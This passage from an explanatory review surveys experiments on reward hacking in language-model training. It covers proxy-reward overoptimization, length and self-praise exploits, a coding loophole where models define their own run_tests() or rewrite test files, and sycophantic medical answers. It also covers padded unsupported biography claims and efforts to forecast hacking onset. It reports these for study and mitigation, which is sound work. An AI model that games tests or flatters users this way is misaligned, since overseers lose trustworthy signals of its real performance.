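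Gao and colleagues tried formulas with a finite slope at zero. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) made predictions at large distances substantially worse, so they kept the original formula. This is a good reason to trust the original formula late in training, but it doesn't show whether the formula is accurate at the start.

A theoretical limit confirms that the infinite slope is wrong. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy at KL divergence K can raise the average gold score by at most σ√(2K). With σ = 1, as in the scaled scores of Gao and colleagues, this limit is about 1.4d, where d = √K. Any curve with infinite slope at zero exceeds this limit when d is small enough. The average can also fall by no more than σ√(2K), because the same argument applies to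 the negative of the score. At 0.01 nats, the average can change by at most about 0.14, so even hacking that begins at the first step produces only a small dip in true reward at first.

The experiment's design also favoured improvement early in training. The comparisons came from the policy's own answers, so they covered its outputs best at the first step, and the gold model's labels contained no noise.

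Averaging over many prompts also hides those for which optimization quickly selects a bad answer. Gao and colleagues applied best-of-n sampling to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a 12-million-parameter proxy to select the answer. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30 was a muddled sentence about stirring liquid, with a proxy score of 0.65 and a gold score of −0.15. A bad answer therefore displaced the right one between 1.4 and 2.4 nats of KL divergence.

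On average, PPO initially gained less true reward than best-of-n sampling for the same rise in proxy reward, although it later reached a higher peak. So some of PPO's early progress on the proxy brought no matching improvement in true reward, even in runs where true reward was rising.

### Later measurements of the curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same curve describes DPO and two related methods. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL constraint. They took the true reward to be how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

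The RL formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d had a similar error. A quadratic has a finite slope at zero, so it can fall from the start. The data therefore give no reason to prefer the RL formula, which rules out an early decline.

In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models trained with weak KL constraints did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The researchers saved only four intermediate checkpoints per run, so they could have missed earlier peaks.

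Aouad and colleagues studied how the amount of comparison data affects the gold score, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached followed a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this rule explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A rule using ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but the growth is clearly slow. Without the constant, the full 500-fold increase in M would raise the peak by only about 40%.

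Their theory also indicates that optimising beyond a distance of about ln(pM) nats, where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, can't add to the achievable gain. Ten times as much data therefore extends the useful distance by only 2.3 nats. This suggests that over-optimisation starts at a smaller KL divergence when comparisons are scarce. However, the reported fits concern the height of the peak rather than its position, and the experiments selected or reweighted the initial policy's answers instead of training a policy.

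### Length as an early shortcut

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that, across three datasets, RLHF relied to a surprising extent on making answers longer. Length is a natural candidate for an early hack because the policy's answers to a prompt already vary in length. If the reward model favours longer ones, the first update can make them more likely.

Longer answers aren't always worse, however. Gao and colleagues describe how, if the longer answer was usually better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then lengthens its answers past the point where this was true. They had seen such overlong answers in other experiments. By contrast, *A Long Way to Go* questions whether the reported improvements from PPO were real.

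Rafailov and colleagues provide evidence about when RLHF relies on length. For each model and checkpoint, they measured how well an answer's length predicted how much training had raised the answer's probability. Length was a better predictor when the KL budget was small, which makes it an early shortcut if "early" means at low KL divergence. It was also a better predictor for small models than for large ones. They suggest that a policy relies more on the simplest features in the data when its capacity or KL budget is limited.

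It is less clear whether this early reliance on length did harm. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training objective, win rates at small KL budgets were lower than without it. Either the longer summaries were better, or GPT-4's judgments also favored length. The correction did not prevent the later decline and may have made it worse, so length was not the only flaw these policies exploited.

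### Limiting the reward

If true reward falls only once the proxy reward is high, a developer can try to keep the proxy reward below that level. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and a reward model fitted to public comparisons. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged whether the policy's answers were better than the initial policy's. As training continued, the policy's win rate fell while the proxy reward kept rising. After one pass through the data, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 0.1%, compared with 50% by definition for the initial policy.

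Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. A fixed ceiling on the reward, such as 5.0, had a similar effect, and lower ceilings helped more. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. The two results are compatible because stopping early improves a run that would otherwise go too far.

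No particular ceiling carries over to other reward models, since adding a constant to every score leaves all preferences unchanged. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the score of a reference answer and passing the difference through an S-shaped curve:

$$r_{\text{shaped}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

The shaped reward changes fastest when the policy's answer scores about the same as the reference, and hardly at all when it scores far higher. Suppose a hack scores 1 point more than a good answer. Its lead in shaped reward is 0.23 if the good answer scores the same as the reference, but only 0.004 if the good answer is already 5 points above it. Training with this reward raised the benchmark win rate to 70.8%.

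The S-shaped curve is based on the assumption that early gains are mostly real and later ones are suspect. That held in these runs, where a curve with a slow start gave lower win rates early on and still led to hacking later. But if the initial policy already produces many bad answers that the reward model scores highly, the steep initial slope helps make those answers more common too. The S-shaped curve also never changes which of two answers scores higher. A hard ceiling can give a hacked answer and a good one the same score, but policy-gradient training then favours whichever kind is more common.

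Fu and colleagues also tested ODIN, a reward model with separate components for length and quality, and used only the quality component to train the policy. The resulting policy won none of the benchmark comparisons, and its answers grew to four times their initial length, compared with just over twice under the ordinary reward. The quality score was evidently still linked to length in the answers that optimisation produced, even though that link had been removed in the training comparisons.

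The collapse may have come partly from PPO's critic as well as from errors in the reward model. The critic is a second network, trained to predict the rewards that an unfinished answer will earn, and very large rewards made it unstable. Reward shaping helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. The runs provide little evidence about the first updates, because the first checkpoint came after a tenth of the data.

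### Biases planted in a judge

Some developers replace the reward model with an AI judge that scores answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written in words. A judge may have many biases, which makes it hard to tell which of them a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced one bias at a time. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. They treated the score without the bonus as the true reward.

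They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on general instructions and on medical questions. The planted biases favoured certain words (lexical bias), blessing phrases (tone), a fixed layout (format) or praise of the answer itself (self-praise). Hacking emerged in six of the eight combinations of bias and task. They defined onset by a clear gap between the two rewards together with a visible share of the planted feature among high-scoring answers, rather than by the half-of-rollouts threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result.

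They link the onset of hacking to how closely a bias is entangled with the task. Over the first 60 steps, before any hacking, they measured the association between the planted feature and success as an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones and below 1 if it is less common.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score after training |
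|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medical | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Within each task, a higher odds ratio goes with an earlier onset, and the order stayed the same when the bonus was changed to 0.3 or 1.0. Across all six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, which is suggestive but just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature tends to occur in good answers, training reinforces it along with those answers before the policy has learned to exploit the bonus.

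Entanglement probably explains only part of the difference in when hacking began. Suppose that half of the answers without the feature succeed, and that success is worth 1 point. With an odds ratio of 0.53, answers with the feature succeed 35% of the time, so their average lead is 0.35, including the bonus. With an odds ratio of 1.09, the lead is 0.52, which is only 1.5 times as large, yet hacking began four times as early. The feature's starting frequency, which an odds ratio doesn't measure, may explain some of the remaining difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity is why no hacking emerged with the tone bias on instructions or the format bias on medical questions.

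Once hacking began, its speed depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy for each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for the lexical, tone and self-praise biases, but only 66% of the time for the layout. Hacking with the layout also spread most slowly, and the layout's share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

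Self-praise was the last hack to emerge in both tasks, and it left the lowest scores. The untrained model scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on the medical one, and training without a planted bias raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4. With the two early hacks, the model still improved slightly on medical questions, though less than it did without a planted bias. A feature that fits easily into good answers can spread early and leave much of their quality intact, whereas one that competes with the task spreads later and displaces more of that quality. On instructions, however, even the early lexical hack left the model worse than before training.

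### Changes to the initial policy

Few experiments with learned rewards vary the initial policy. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Over-optimisation therefore did not start earlier with the larger policy, though a comparison of only two sizes is limited evidence.

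In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that cautious training before reinforcement learning can make later hacking worse. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO, using three strengths of pull towards a reference policy. They then applied reinforcement learning against the average score of three small reward models, with accuracy on school mathematics problems as the true reward. Their measure of hacking damage was 31 with the weakest pull, 43 with the middle one and 146 with the strongest. Hacking also began earliest with the strongest pull. In their explanation, a strong pull leaves a policy that produces fewer kinds of answer, and the reward models disagree more about those answers.

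The evidence for this is thin. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation of 1.0, but with only three runs, that would happen by chance one time in six. The initial policies were also almost equally narrow. Their entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its predictions, was between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three cases. The paper's derivation shows entropy rising with a stronger pull, which contradicts its explanation. The KL penalty during reinforcement learning also depended on the same coefficient, so the three runs differed in more than their starting points.

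Another problem is that the measure of damage depends heavily on the initial rewards. It divides each reward by its initial value, subtracts the true reward from the proxy and adds up only the positive differences. In the run with the weakest pull, the difference fell as low as −3 million. A difference of that size would result if the first accuracy measurement was zero, because the formula would then divide by the tiny constant it uses to avoid division by zero. Almost any correct answer at a later step would then make the difference negative, so that step would add nothing to the damage. The low damage in this run may therefore come from a single poor measurement at the start.

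### Ranking accuracy as a predictor

Developers usually judge a reward model, before training a policy with it, by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Rafailov and colleagues found that in DPO and related methods, among models of the same size, the ranking accuracy of the reward implied by the policy had no discernible relationship with the policy's win rate.

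Shang and colleagues tried to improve ranking accuracy by using their theory of which reward errors do harm. The standard measure counts a full error when a reward model misorders two bad answers, even if both score too low for training to favour either. Their versions take into account how much harm the theory predicts each mistake will do under policy-gradient training.

In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually predicted performance after RLHF better than standard accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. Taking the initial policy's outputs into account helps, but it does not yet make a reward model's effects reliably predictable. The measures also aim to predict how good the model is after training, not when hacking begins.

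The same paper found a related problem with automatic checks that give partial credit. If the initial policy is noticeably more likely to produce partly correct outputs than fully correct ones, rewarding the partly correct outputs can stall training at a mediocre output, as the paper's theorems describe.

### Errors that both models share

A gold model lets researchers change one thing at a time, such as the size of the proxy or the amount of data, while the target stays fixed. But the gold model can be wrong too. For the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in. The gold model gave this answer 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", 0.48. The simulated true reward recovered on this prompt even though the best-scoring answer was wrong.

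Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may make correlated errors, and that labels can differ from what people want. If the proxy and the gold model both score a hack highly, it counts as a good output in the experiment. Wang and colleagues' results include a likely example. The self-praise bias lowered their model's score on the instruction benchmark from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, went from 10.3 to 10.5. They suspect that the judge's preferences match some of the hacks.

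Errors shared by the proxy and gold reward models could matter most at the start of training, when a policy can increase the length or flattery already present in its ordinary answers. If the gold model also rewards these features, its scores will rise even if the answers are no better. Some of the early rise in the published curves may therefore be hacking, but the gold model's scores can't show how much.

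## Experiments that plant an exploit and vary its starting frequency

Researchers can test the effect of starting frequency most directly by planting an exploit in the reward. They then know which outputs are hacks, so they can count them before training and track them during it. In these experiments, rarer exploits usually took longer to spread. But exploits that the initial policy almost never used still came to dominate in many runs, especially when honest attempts often failed.

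### A hidden reward for one word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to varying starting frequency alone. The company, which offers hosted training for language models, had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, write stories about an ancient forest. Each run lasted 100 steps and rewarded stories that contained one particular word, which the prompt didn't mention.

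| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The word spread later when it started out rarer. A fivefold drop in starting frequency, from 7.81% to 1.56%, added only 7 steps, while a further tenfold drop added more than 80. Prime Intellect's figures show the delay growing faster below 1%, although it describes the relationship as flattening there.

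These delays fall between the two extremes that the theory predicts. Suppose a softmax policy has only two outcomes, a story with the word and a story without it. Going from "forgotten" to "Tuesday" would make the delay 2.6 times as long under the natural gradient and about 39 times as long under the ordinary policy gradient. The observed delay was a little over 9 times as long. Dividing advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, would make it about 8 times as long. Prime Intellect doesn't name its algorithm, so the match could be a coincidence.

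The evidence is less precise than it looks in the table. The post doesn't mention any repeated runs. Its starting frequencies match counts of 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535 in 640 samples, so the figure for "Tuesday" probably comes from a single story. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true frequency from about 0.004% to 0.9%, so the order of the three rarest words is uncertain.

The words also differ in how well they fit a forest story. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", the model began writing a different kind of story. For example, the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such changes. "Tuesday" may therefore have spread slowly partly because the model had to change so much else about its stories.

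Another limitation is that a story can contain "Tuesday" and still be good. These runs measure how quickly the rewarded feature spreads, but it can spread without displacing good outputs. The policy-gradient condition compares the product of probability and advantage for a hack with the same product for good outputs, and this experiment varies only the hack's product.

### The chance of sampling a rare hack

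Training can't reward a hack until the policy produces one. By the earlier best-of-n formula, a hack that occurs in 0.16% of rollouts appears at least once in about 2.5% of groups of 16 rollouts and about 10% of groups of 64.

However, a training step usually includes several groups, so the wait for the first hack can be short. If the batch size of 128 in Prime Intellect's runs counts rollouts, "Tuesday" at its initial frequency would appear in about 18% of steps, and would first appear after five or six steps on average. The delay was about 100 steps, so most of it must come from slow growth after the first appearance.

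The wait for a hack to first appear matters more when the hack is much rarer. Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe. In the simple theory, this is true if training continues forever, but the experiment didn't test hacks rarer than about one in 640. A run of 100 steps with 128 rollouts each produces 12,800 outputs. A hack with a constant frequency of one in a million would have about a 1% chance of appearing in that run, although training on similar outputs could raise its frequency.

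Once a hack appears, how strongly it is reinforced depends on the other rollouts in its group. Suppose hacks and correct answers both score 1, failures score 0, and the algorithm divides advantages by their standard deviation. A lone hack among 15 failures has an advantage of about 3.9. If eight of the other 15 rollouts are correct, its advantage drops to about 0.9. The same hack therefore gets more than four times as much reinforcement on a prompt the policy can't solve as on one it solves about half the time.

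### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

To see how the main task affects hacking, Prime Intellect also gave the model prompts with explicit requirements. For example, one prompt asked for five sentences on the benefits of exercise, in lower case and without commas. The reward was a weighted average of a visible score for meeting the requirements and a hidden score for including the word "silver". The five runs below used the same prompts and hidden word but calculated the visible score differently.

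| What the visible score required | Visible score during training | Steps until half of answers contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Passing every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Passing the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | 0.67, rising to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | 0.72, rising to 0.90 | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the visible task was impossible, somewhat more slowly when the model had already solved it, and most slowly when the model could gradually improve at it. Prime Intellect explains this as competition for a limited amount of gradient. If the model has nothing to learn from the visible task, the hidden reward determines the updates.

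The simple theory doesn't predict this competition in general. If including "silver" has no effect on the visible score, the exact gradient pushes towards the word equally hard whatever the visible task. Dividing advantages by their standard deviation could create competition, because variation in the visible score would then shrink the advantage from "silver". This would also explain why impossible and solved tasks had similar effects, since in both cases every answer gets the same visible score. Alternatively, including the word may have made it harder to pass the checks.

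The differences are also small, given that they come from single runs. An apparently similar run without a system prompt took 64 steps, compared with 58 in the table, so gaps of several steps may be noise. The gap between 38 and 77 steps is less likely to be noise, although changing the starting frequency had a much larger effect in the forest stories.

Two attempts to discourage the word "silver" had the opposite effect. Prime Intellect added a requirement that no word contain the letter "v", which rules it out. Hacking became more likely, apparently because the requirement was so hard to meet that it limited the visible score. In another run, a system prompt told the model not to write about metals, and hacking took off at step 41 instead of 64. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it also took off earlier, at step 53 instead of 66. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made "silver"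 more likely. If so, the instruction raised the hack's starting frequency, but the post doesn't report how often the word appeared under each prompt before training.

### A loophole in coding tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied a hack that competes directly with solving the task. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems. In the prompt, they told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its answer, but not that defining its own function with that name would replace the real tests and could let a wrong program pass. A hack earned the same reward as a correct solution.

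Wong and colleagues used GRPO with 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. They counted a run as reward hacking once hacks outnumbered correct answers. On the standard set of hard problems, the untrained model solved about 20% of attempts and almost never hacked, but all ten runs ended up reward hacking. The model did improve first, and its average solve rate was about 35% when hacking broke out.

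This outcome may be consistent with the theory for equal scores, which predicts that the more common of two equally rewarded outputs increases its lead, but only on a single prompt. Across many problems, the hack has an advantage because it works on all of them, not just one as a correct solution does. On problems that the model can't solve, the hack may be the only output that earns a high reward. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, reinforcing the hack there can also make it more common on problems that the model can solve.

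The mixture-of-strategies model described earlier captures this better. In that model, the policy chooses between an honest attempt, which succeeds 35% of the time, and the hack, which nearly always succeeds. The hack then leads by about 0.65 in average reward, although a correct program and a hack score the same. Because failures now count as part of the honest strategy, there are only two strategies, and the worse one always earns less than the policy's average. Honest attempts therefore have a negative advantage on average, and the hack gains on them from any starting frequency. Rarity slows the hack's growth, but there is no initial period in which honest attempts gain on it.

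This model predicts that easier problems should delay hacking, because honest attempts then earn more. Wong and colleagues tested this with an equally large set of easier problems, of which the untrained model solved about 49%. Only six of the ten runs ended up reward hacking. With so few runs, a difference at least this large between the two sets would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The evidence on timing is stronger, since hacking began about 70 steps later on average with the easier problems, a highly significant difference.

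They also extended the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps, and the final hacking rates barely changed. Under the simple theory, the hack should eventually take over in every run, but the delay can evidently last longer than a typical training run, at least when honest attempts succeed often enough.

The number of hacks before training may understate how close a policy is to hacking. Some answers replace the tests but also solve the problem correctly, so Wong and colleagues don't count them as hacks. Training still rewards them, which can make replacing the tests more common. The model could therefore learn much of the exploit from answers that aren't counted as hacks.

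In another comparison, the model earned partial reward for passing some of the tests. Hacking then began slightly later, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The model found its first hack no later than it did without partial reward, but the hack took longer to spread. The first 50 hacks had a lower average advantage, probably because partial reward raised the average score of the other answers.

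### Hacks that resemble ordinary answers

The same paper includes two tasks closer to those in RLHF, where the untrained model already shows some of the unwanted behaviour. In one, the model answers medical questions, and the user suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it agrees with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the user. Training made the model more likely to accept wrong diagnoses, even though correct answers got twice the reward.

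This resembles the theoretical case in which training stalls at a mediocre output, because agreeing with the user is easy and earns an above-average reward when the right diagnosis is hard to find.

The other task is to write a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. The reward combines the number of checkable claims, the share of them that a Wikipedia extract supports, and the quality of the writing. Wong and colleagues created the loophole by doubling the weight on the number of claims. Before training, a biography contained four or five checkable claims on average, and the extract supported 23% of them. After training without a countermeasure, a biography contained about 14 claims on average, and the extract supported 11% of them.

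Hacking began much earlier here than in the coding task, so the runs lasted only 200 steps. This is consistent with hacks spreading sooner when they exaggerate something the initial policy already does. The model's ordinary biographies already contained many unsupported claims, so it didn't have to discover a trick. The comparison isn't a clean test of starting frequency, though, because the two tasks also have very different rewards.

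### Hacking examples in the fine-tuning data

Another way to change a hack's starting frequency is to include examples of it in supervised fine-tuning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) did this with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine several numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test. It can therefore pass by changing the target or rewriting the test to accept anything, but it earns true reward only by solving the puzzle.

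The fine-tuning data came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept every example that passed the test, as developers commonly do, including the ones where o4-mini cheated. These made up 1.2% of about 15,600 examples, or roughly 190.

Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning, while the other six improved at the puzzle. With the fine-tuning, several of those six began hacking within 100 steps, although they had hardly ever hacked at the start. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked on 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation.

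A control experiment shows that the cheating examples caused this change. Khalifa and colleagues removed them from the data and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model came to solve about 78% of puzzles. So few examples could plausibly have this effect because training samples rollouts in groups of eight. If a model hacked in 1.2% of rollouts after fine-tuning, about 9% of groups would contain at least one hack.

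The examples also determined which hack took over. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, one of the ways o4-mini had cheated. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack without fine-tuning, always changed the target instead. Both exploits earn full reward, so the reward can't explain the difference. Reinforcement learning seems to have amplified the exploit each model was already more likely to produce.

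Khalifa and colleagues then varied the share of hacks while keeping the data at 2,000 examples. In three small models, hacking began earlier when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. With Llama-3.2-3B, all three shares led to hacking in about 80% of outputs, so the share affected only the timing. With Qwen2.5-3B, hacking levelled off at about 19% of outputs when the share was 5% and at roughly half when it was higher.

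Comparing the two experiments suggests that the proportion of hacks matters more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after seeing about 190 hacks among 15,600 examples, but about 80% of the time after seeing only 100 among 2,000. The larger dataset also gave the model much more practice at solving puzzles honestly, which would have made honest solutions more competitive with the hack.

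Fine-tuning on data that includes a small share of hacks may still reduce hacking if it makes honest solutions much more common. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone. Apparently the same model hacked only 19% of the time when it was first fine-tuned on data that was 95% honest. A cleaner comparison would be needed to confirm this effect.

The results vary considerably between models. Llama-3.1-8B received the same contaminated data as the others and still almost never hacked. Qwen3 models took longer to start hacking than Qwen2.5 models. All the models began reinforcement learning with hacking rates near zero, so a developer couldn't have used those rates to predict which models would hack. Studies of prediction have the same problem. The paper doesn't mention repeated runs with different seeds, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

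Work by other groups supports both the general pattern and the caution. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzle with demonstrations, 10% of which were hacks, and a model trained only on the proxy reward quickly learned the exploit. But *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports that early attempts, mainly with Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, failed to produce hacking through reinforcement learning. A model may therefore not find an available loophole during a run of ordinary length. EleutherAI also found that Llama models were much worse at finding exploits, even when asked to look for them, which may help explain why Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking.

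### Half credit for half a solution

Shang and colleagues tested their theory about partial credit with prompts that each contained two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. All prompts in a dataset had the same two constraints, and only responses that met both counted as correct. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO under two rewards. One gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

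If the untrained model met one constraint much more often than the other, half credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. Responses that met only that constraint were the mediocre output here, like the sycophantic answers in the medical task. Rewarding only full solutions could teach the model both constraints. When the untrained model met the two constraints about equally often, both reward schemes tended to work well.

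The drawback of rewarding only full solutions is that they may be too rare to learn from. Suppose the model meets the easy constraint 60% of the time and the hard one 1% of the time, independently. It then meets both 0.6% of the time, so a group of 16 rollouts has about a 9% chance of containing a full solution. The group has about a 15% chance of containing a rollout that meets the hard constraint, and half credit rewards any such rollout for doing so, even if it misses the easy constraint.

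Shang and colleagues note an exception to their main result. For some pairs of constraints with very different starting probabilities, the model learned both quickly if partial solutions earned half credit, even when it failed to learn them with reward only for full solutions. They conclude that the initial probability of meeting a constraint isn't the only thing that determines how easily a model learns it.

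## Experiments that try to predict when hacking takes over

If developers could forecast when hacking will take over, they could change a run's settings beforehand or stop the run in time. The simplest method is to count the initial policy's hacks and predict an earlier onset when there are more. This works when runs differ only in the hack, as with Prime Intellect's rewarded words, but it can fail when the policies or training settings also differ. More elaborate methods predict better but need information a developer may not have, such as labelled hacks from earlier runs.

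### A large set of coding runs

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice site. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or a flawed check, so a hack could earn as much as a correct solution.

In 305 of the 325 runs, the flaw was the one Wong and colleagues had used, which lets a program define its own run_tests() function. But Deng and colleagues count more programs as hacks, including failed attempts to cheat and correct solutions that also replace the tests with weaker ones. In the other 20 runs, the prompt asked for minimal code and the flawed check ran only the examples shown in the prompt. A program counted as a hack if it passed all of these examples and none of the remaining tests.

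Some policies that hacked more often before training took substantially longer to reach onset, the step at which half of all rollouts are hacks. Other policies rarely hacked at first but learned the exploit quickly. Onset also depended on the rest of the training recipe, including the prompts, their order, and settings such as the learning rate. Deng and colleagues therefore built SimHack, a simulator that takes the whole recipe into account.

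### How SimHack simulates a run

For each prompt, SimHack tracks the probabilities of three behaviours (a correct solution, a hack, and anything else) rather than the network's parameters. The starting values come from sampling the initial policy, with 1,024 rollouts per prompt for the run_tests() loophole.

At each simulated step, SimHack takes the prompts that the planned run would use and samples the planned number of rollouts for each from the current probabilities, so a rare hack may or may not appear. It then updates the probabilities for every prompt, including those outside the batch.

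The update changes logits. Let Δ_{i,k} be the total change so far in the logit of behaviour k on prompt i, where k is either "correct" or "hack" and the logit is relative to "anything else". Apart from a smoothing term, each step applies

$$\Delta_{i,k} \;\leftarrow\; \Delta_{i,k} + \eta\,\big(A_{i,k}\,\Delta_{i,k} + b_{i,k}\big)$$

where η follows the learning rate. The term b can start a change from zero, while A strengthens or weakens a change already under way. Both are weighted sums over the correct and hacking rollouts in the batch, and each rollout counts in proportion to its advantage, normalised as in GRPO. The weights represent how strongly reinforcing a behaviour on one prompt affects each behaviour on another.

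Suppose the initial policy solves a prompt 20% of the time and hacks it 2%. If training raises the logit for correct solutions by 1 and the logit for hacks by 3, the policy now solves the prompt 32% of the time and hacks it 23%. This can happen even if no rollout hacked that prompt, because hacks on other prompts also raise the logit for hacking this one.

Deng and colleagues fit the weights to a few completed runs so that the simulated probabilities match the real policy's behaviour at each step. To reduce the number of values to learn, they compute each weight as an inner product of two short vectors, one for the prompt and behaviour that training reinforced and one for the prompt and behaviour affected. Shang and colleagues' theory also used inner products to describe how reinforcing one output affects similar ones, but SimHack estimates these effects from data and extends them across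 prompts.

Finally, SimHack repeats the simulation 100 times to get a distribution of onset steps, since identical runs can differ by chance.

### The accuracy of the forecasts

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe. They then forecast onset for the larger model under eight recipes, and also ran each recipe ten times. For comparison, they used five of the ten real runs to predict the other five.

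| Forecast | Error in median onset | Loss for early onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 7.9% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 8.3% | 0.67 |

SimHack was fitted to a smaller model, but it forecasts onset better than real runs of the recipe in question, partly because onset varies between identical runs. The forecast from real runs and the outcome are both medians of five runs, so both are noisy. SimHack's forecast uses 100 simulated runs, so most of the noise is in the outcome alone.

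Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, which had a lower learning rate. This is probably because none of its runs reached onset, in which case Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset. Without this recipe, the errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs.

SimHack has less of an advantage in predicting unusually early hacking. The loss in the table measures errors in predicting the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. It penalises a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early. SimHack's average loss was only slightly lower than the real runs', and it did worse on three of the seven informative recipes.

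The forecasts take fairly little compute. The ten smaller runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model. Not counting the compute used to sample the initial policy, SimHack saves GPU-hours once it replaces three of the larger runs.

### Training settings that change the onset

Hacking took over earlier when there were more rollouts per prompt. Deng and colleagues explain that a larger group of rollouts is more likely to include a rare hack. GRPO's normalisation could add to this effect. If a group of G rollouts contains one hack and G − 1 failures, the hack's normalised advantage is √(G − 1). While hacks are rare, the average push towards them therefore roughly doubles when G rises from 16 to 64.

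Larger groups protected some runs from hacking in Geodesic's simulations, but only where the average path didn't lead to hacking. In these coding runs, the average path does seem to lead to hacking.

Starting with easy prompts also led to earlier onset than many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard prompts until late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. Part of the effect may come from their measure of onset, which counts hacks among the rollouts of each training step. Hacks can make up more than half of the rollouts in a batch of hard prompts when they would not in a mixed batch from the same policy.

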